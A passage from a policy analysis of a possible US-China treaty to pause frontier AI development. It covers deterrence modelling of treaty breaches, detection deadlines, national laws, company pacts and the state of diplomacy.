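| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

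Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous, and so more valuable, without changing the gain from cheating. In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, these countries could at least begin an agreement.

Growth in computing power shortens the response window in this model, so a treaty could also slow this by limiting new chips. A limit on installed computing speed would then protect the window as well as restrict what each site can do.

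### What the dates depend on

The 18.9-month figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan chose illustrative numbers for the monitoring cost, the chances of catastrophe, and the values countries place on survival and on control of AI, and says that no evidence guides the choice of those values. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The leader could also cheat, and the model assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

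The most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out the whole pause would fall behind for a time but still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower's breach wouldn't be worthwhile. It is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance for military advantage.

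The model also doesn't include false reports of a breach. Suppose monitoring produced them at a rate of 0.01 a month, or about one every eight years. Over 18.9 months, there would be a 17% chance of at least one. If every report restarted the race, a treaty could easily collapse even though nobody had cheated. A report should therefore trigger an audit before any restart.

The result is too optimistic in some ways because the model leaves out the chance that a catastrophe could happen before a breach is found, and the possibility that governments care less about distant losses. Either would make being caught late less of a threat, so deterrence would need more monitoring. But the model also covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have an extra reason to keep it. Even when all the conditions hold, both countries may still race if each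 expects the other to.

### Would the other side really restart?

Restarting a race also endangers the country that restarts it. A rival that expects the injured country to back down has no reason to fear detection, however good the monitoring is.

In the main example, the injured country's threat to restart development is only just credible. If the country waits, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, it gives up control of AI to its rival, and its payoff is 0.6. If it restarts, it recovers half the control, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 40% and it has to pay for development. Its payoff is then 1.0, so restarting is better. If the race carried a chance of catastrophe above 53%, waiting would be better and the threat would not be credible.

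The 40% figure is lower than the risk in the scenario that supplies the rest of Gan's model, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At 80%, the leader would rather wait than race, so its threat to race isn't credible and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat credible. But the shrinking window ends the agreement at month 10.4, so the agreement works for just over four months.

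The danger of a race makes countries want a treaty but also makes them reluctant to enforce it, and a less dangerous race doesn't solve the problem. When Gan assumes a lower chance of catastrophe in a race, 28%, the threat to enforce the treaty is credible from the start. But cooperation is then worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, about three days.

A milder response would be easier to believe. The injured country might resume only part of its research, or stop selling chips to the violator. But if the milder response left the violator with a payoff of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the chance of detection needed to deter a breach would rise from 32% to 58% (0.7 / 1.2). If other countries added sanctions that reduced the violator's payoff to zero, 22% would be enough (0.7 / 3.2). Sanctions that do little harm to the injured country are especially useful, because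 they deter without depending on that country's willingness to race.

### Detection deadlines that tighten

A treaty with a fixed detection deadline becomes weaker every month because a cheating follower needs less and less time to overtake the leader. Suppose the treaty promises to detect any breach within a year, which is how long overtaking would take at the start. If the follower starts cheating at month 12, it overtakes the leader 8.6 months later. Inspectors who detect the breach after ten months have met their deadline, but they are too late to prevent the overtaking.

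The deadline also has to leave time to act. If an audit takes three months and a restart takes two, a trigger must go off within seven months of a breach that begins on the first day, within about three and a half months of one that begins at month 12, and within three weeks of one that begins at month 24. An annual audit can't meet these deadlines beyond the start of the pause, and neither can a challenge inspection that waits for slow intelligence work.

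Those five months of delay also shorten the agreement. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement holds only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 11.9 months (6.9 + 5), and it falls below that within about two weeks. At half that cost, the agreement would last about a year. Faster audits may therefore help as much as better sensors.

A treaty could set the deadlines by formula. Every six months, inspectors would use the chip registry to estimate how quickly the follower could catch up, subtract the time needed for an audit and a response, and shorten the intervals between checks to fit the time left. Parties would have to agree on the formula in advance, since a country that had installed many new chips would have reason to dispute the estimate.

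Inspectors could also gain time by ordering the operator to switch off the suspected chips while they investigate. This stops a breach at a declared site from progressing during the audit, and an innocent operator loses only computing time. The order doesn't affect chips that inspectors haven't found, so the deadline for finding hidden sites must be shortened the most.

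## Would rival states accept such a treaty, and what are the alternatives?

Detection deadlines and penalties bind only states that agree to them. A useful AI treaty would need at least the United States and China, and neither has publicly agreed to a binding limit. Even people who want AI to develop more slowly disagree about whether to start with a treaty, a national law or an agreement among companies.

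### The case for starting with a treaty

A dangerous enough model threatens every country, wherever it is trained. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that restraint therefore has to be worldwide, and that a country will keep it up only if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. The United States and China dominate AI development, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier work, and each could bring in its allies.

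Supporters of a treaty want it to restrict training because a finished model is much harder to control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the best freely available models are only about a terabyte. A training run also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all of them have been deleted.

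The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan summarises, is one version of such a treaty. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, developers may train models only in audited clusters, and each side's research is open to the other. The six years between the agreement and the pause may be too long. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

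### National laws first

In the September essay, Amodei proposes first placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. Democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as the two sides can verify compliance, though the steps need not come strictly in that order. Amodei thinks a worldwide agreement to pause is "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

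Amodei doesn't want a full pause because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

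Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law Amodei proposed in November. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The law would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but it would not cap computing power. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds.

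A national law has a practical advantage over a treaty, because a government can send auditors into its own companies without a rival's consent. Those audits would also show which monitoring methods work before a treaty had to rely on them.

The main drawback of domestic rules is that foreign developers can keep going. Gan's model includes two such rules: a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay, similar to Amodei's waiting period, before a new model may do AI research. Both make the leading country's AI safer, but they raise the worldwide chance of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader most when its models are already very capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage.

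Gan's model also supports Amodei's proposal to combine the law with limits on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. In the model, a follower takes longer to catch up if its own research slows or it learns less from the leader.

The AI Futures Project also has a domestic proposal, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In a worked example, the group estimates that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. If those estimates are right, the remaining risk is still a strong reason to want a treaty as well.

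### Agreements among companies and voluntary standards

Amodei wants companies to start agreeing on standards now because they can do so faster than legislatures can pass laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. There may be enough support for this, since Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed the September essay.

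Competition law is an obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be illegal even if they mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its defence that price competition would make structures unsafe. Companies can probably share information about security flaws without much legal risk. A joint promise to delay releases is riskier but would do more to slow a race.

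Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Lawyers have begun to advise companies on the antitrust risk, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). A legislature could remove that risk by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by making the delay mandatory.

Even a lawful agreement would leave the industry to restrain itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to this and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the independence of the evaluators, one of which, Accenture, is to receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years. Similar payments from audited firms to their auditors made pollution auditors in Gujarat lenient.

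Voluntary standards place fewer demands on companies and governments. The White House accord of September 2026 is an example. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable but that its measures could later become law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The best argument for such standards is that companies can try them out quickly and legislators can adopt the ones that work, as they have already done with company safety policies.

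Governments have also agreed on voluntary standards internationally, including the 2019 principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and a 2023 G7 code of conduct. Scholefield and colleagues note that many researchers consider them too weak for a high-risk technology. Such standards are easy to accept partly because ignoring them carries little penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

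### The case for speed

Opponents of restraint fear that a country which slows down will hand the lead to a rival. Abiri quotes several of them. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The same year, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

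Some supporters of pacing share the fear. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which Chinese companies have caught up, authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI, and the best models automate repression. Someone who expects a slowdown to lead to this could reasonably accept a lot of risk to prevent it.

Delay can also harm people. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But most proposals, including the treaty Barnett describes, would let people keep using existing models, so during a pause they would miss only the extra benefits of stronger ones.

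The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that earlier warnings about AI proved exaggerated. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam, and the model now looks primitive. The article also warns that foreign governments could use an international AI regime to restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. A treaty limited to chips, training runs and dangerous capabilities would give them little opportunity to do so.

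Abiri replies that moving faster gives a country a brief lead but doesn't make it secure. Without safety rules, a country is more exposed to hacking and disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Some rules, such as a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, protect the country that adopts them even if its rivals do nothing.

This convincingly answers the claim that regulation always weakens a country, but it is a weaker reason to stop development. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI greatly accelerates AI research, and domestic safeguards don't prevent a hostile state from using its own model. A treaty limit therefore needs a separate argument.

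Rendall and colleagues consider the race as a whole. They argue that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war before anyone wins, and a winner that lost control of its AI would gain nothing. The two camps probably disagree most about how much weight to give this last danger, because someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will worry more about losing the race.

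### Would inspection make a state less safe?

Two governments that want a limit may still be unable to agree on inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who sees enough data centres to rule out cheating may also learn which ones to bomb or hack. An agreement is possible only if inspectors need less access than the host can safely give.

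Whether an AI treaty could let each state keep some military chips secret depends largely on the size of its compute limit. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the parties might tolerate a few thousand hidden chips, because it would take about 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation to reach it within a year. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 80 chips would be enough, so there would be almost no room for secret sites.

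Barnett cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them. Counting chips reveals similarly little, whereas repeating part of a training run exposes the model's weights and data.

For sensitive sites, Barnett suggests relying on satellite images, analysis of power supplies and purchase records. Letting inspectors confirm that the chips are switched off would keep the work secret, but not the site's location.

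Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access, but thezvi writes that they have not fully provided it because they want to protect their intellectual property. A military laboratory would have far more reason to restrict inspectors from a rival state.

Secrecy is dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war because each wrongly believes it is stronger. Inspections would make that mistake less likely, but in some of the race models states take more risks when they learn that a race is close.

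The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers only resources, not any loss of security. If inspections also made the parties less secure, an agreement would be worth less to them and could end sooner than the model predicts.

### Would a limit preserve the leader's lead?

A country that slows down alone gives up some of its lead. If Amodei's waiting period delayed each of four successive generations of models by its full 60 to 90 days, the total delay would be 8 to 12 months, which could erase the whole American lead over China. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models and Chinese developers would have fewer new ones to learn from.

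If the United States and China both slow down, the effect on the American lead depends on what the treaty limits. A ban on training above a certain amount of compute would let the United States keep the stronger models it already has, and China couldn't train equivalents until algorithms improved. A ceiling on capability would let China continue until it reached the ceiling, so the American lead would shrink or disappear. The United States therefore has a reason to prefer the compute ban, while China has a reason to prefer the ceiling.

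The conditions that make a slowdown acceptable to many Americans give China little reason to join one. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and would maintain export controls while seeking China's cooperation. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global AI governance.

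The United States could let China buy more chips for monitored data centres in return for accepting inspections. But more chips would help China catch up faster if it later broke the agreement. In Gan's main example, cooperation isn't worthwhile when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. The United States would therefore have to limit how many chips it offered, or offer other benefits, such as access to finished models.

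### Large companies and state projects

Critics of Amodei's plan also expect it to protect the largest companies. *The American Conservative* and *The Blaze* both argue that established developers can afford compliance costs that new ones can't. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, adds that the companies with the most lawyers would help write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

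The objection is weak if the limit is high. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each H100, the computing alone for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million. A company that can pay this can probably also pay for an audit. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, so a limit at that level would affect many start-ups and some universities.

Companies face the same choice as states between a compute ban and a capability ceiling. A compute ban would let today's leaders keep selling large models that newcomers couldn't legally match. A capability ceiling would hold back the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up. A treaty with a compute ban could reduce the leaders' advantage by requiring them to sell access to their existing models on equal terms.

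State projects are harder to police because the government would be checking itself. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A government that had started such a programme would have little interest in stopping it. Amodei's proposed law, as Diario TI describes it, would apply to frontier companies, so a government laboratory could fall outside it. Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

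A treaty that covers military projects needs a way to check them. Barnett explains that a state that refuses inspections can't prove it has no secret project, even if it is telling the truth. Few researchers can now advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into classified work. That clue will be less useful as AI does more of the research. Foreign inspectors, or records that track chips from the factory, would give better assurance than a government's promise to supervise its own military.

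### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China began a formal dialogue about AI in September 2026. It includes talks on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before the summit, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China held the same position. President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

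The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

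Trump's position makes a strict treaty unlikely for now. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, he told reporters that guardrails were acceptable if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. That condition leaves some room for a limit that binds both countries equally.

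Britain is trying to involve a broader group of countries. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it presides over the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

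None of these initiatives yet has the main parts of a treaty:

| Initiative | Limit | Inspection right | Audit trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen talks | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| White House accord | None | None for governments, though each company agrees to work with an outside auditor | None |
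| Manchester Compact (proposed) | None announced | "Independent checks", with no details yet | None announced |

The incident channel could be the easiest to build on. If the two countries agreed on which incidents they must report, they could later agree that the most serious ones give the other side a right to ask questions, and eventually to inspect. They would first need a common definition of an incident, because otherwise each could decide that its own accidents didn't count.

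### Does waiting make a treaty harder?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling, and each chip missing from official records makes a hidden cluster easier to build. Better ways to train a model across many small sites would make hidden chips more useful. Economies may also become so dependent on AI that voters resist a limit, and AI companies may gain political influence.

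Better algorithms may also weaken a compute limit much faster than expected if they improve more than threefold a year. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold, with threefold at the low end. At the highest rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need only 10^24 FLOP less than 14 months from now. Governments can't make people forget a better algorithm or be sure of recovering a dangerous model after someone has copied it.

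Governments may get no warning before it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do. Barnett therefore wants them to act early.

The same uncertainty can be a reason to wait, because a treaty signed now might set the wrong limit. A rule written in 2023 might well have counted only pre-training compute and missed the later gains from reinforcement learning. Restraint can also come too soon to be useful, and Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. A bad limit could burden harmless research, push developers towards methods that are harder to monitor, and discredit the idea of a treaty. Rivals that had bargained hard over a limit might also be slow to change it.

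Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to review compute thresholds every year or even every couple of months. Such reviews would help if a threshold were set too high or too low, but not if compute is the wrong thing to measure.

Governments can also prepare for a limit before choosing one. Barnett recommends that they track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring equipment, require companies to report on capabilities, and exchange information with rivals. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, likewise favour steps that would have little downside if the risks proved exaggerated but would make a slowdown possible if they didn't.

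The agreements that protect the ozone layer developed in a similar order. In 1985 the Vienna Convention committed countries to cooperate on research and monitoring. Two years later the Montreal Protocol limited specific chemicals, and the parties have since tightened those limits. A first AI agreement could set up a chip registry, joint tests of monitoring equipment and a shared definition of incidents, and leave the numbers to a later protocol.

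This approach has drawbacks. A registry would reveal each side's computing power to its rivals, and governments might treat the preparations as a substitute for a limit. The first agreement could reduce the second problem by setting a date for negotiations on a limit and naming events that would bring the date forward, such as the development of a model that can do most AI research without human help.
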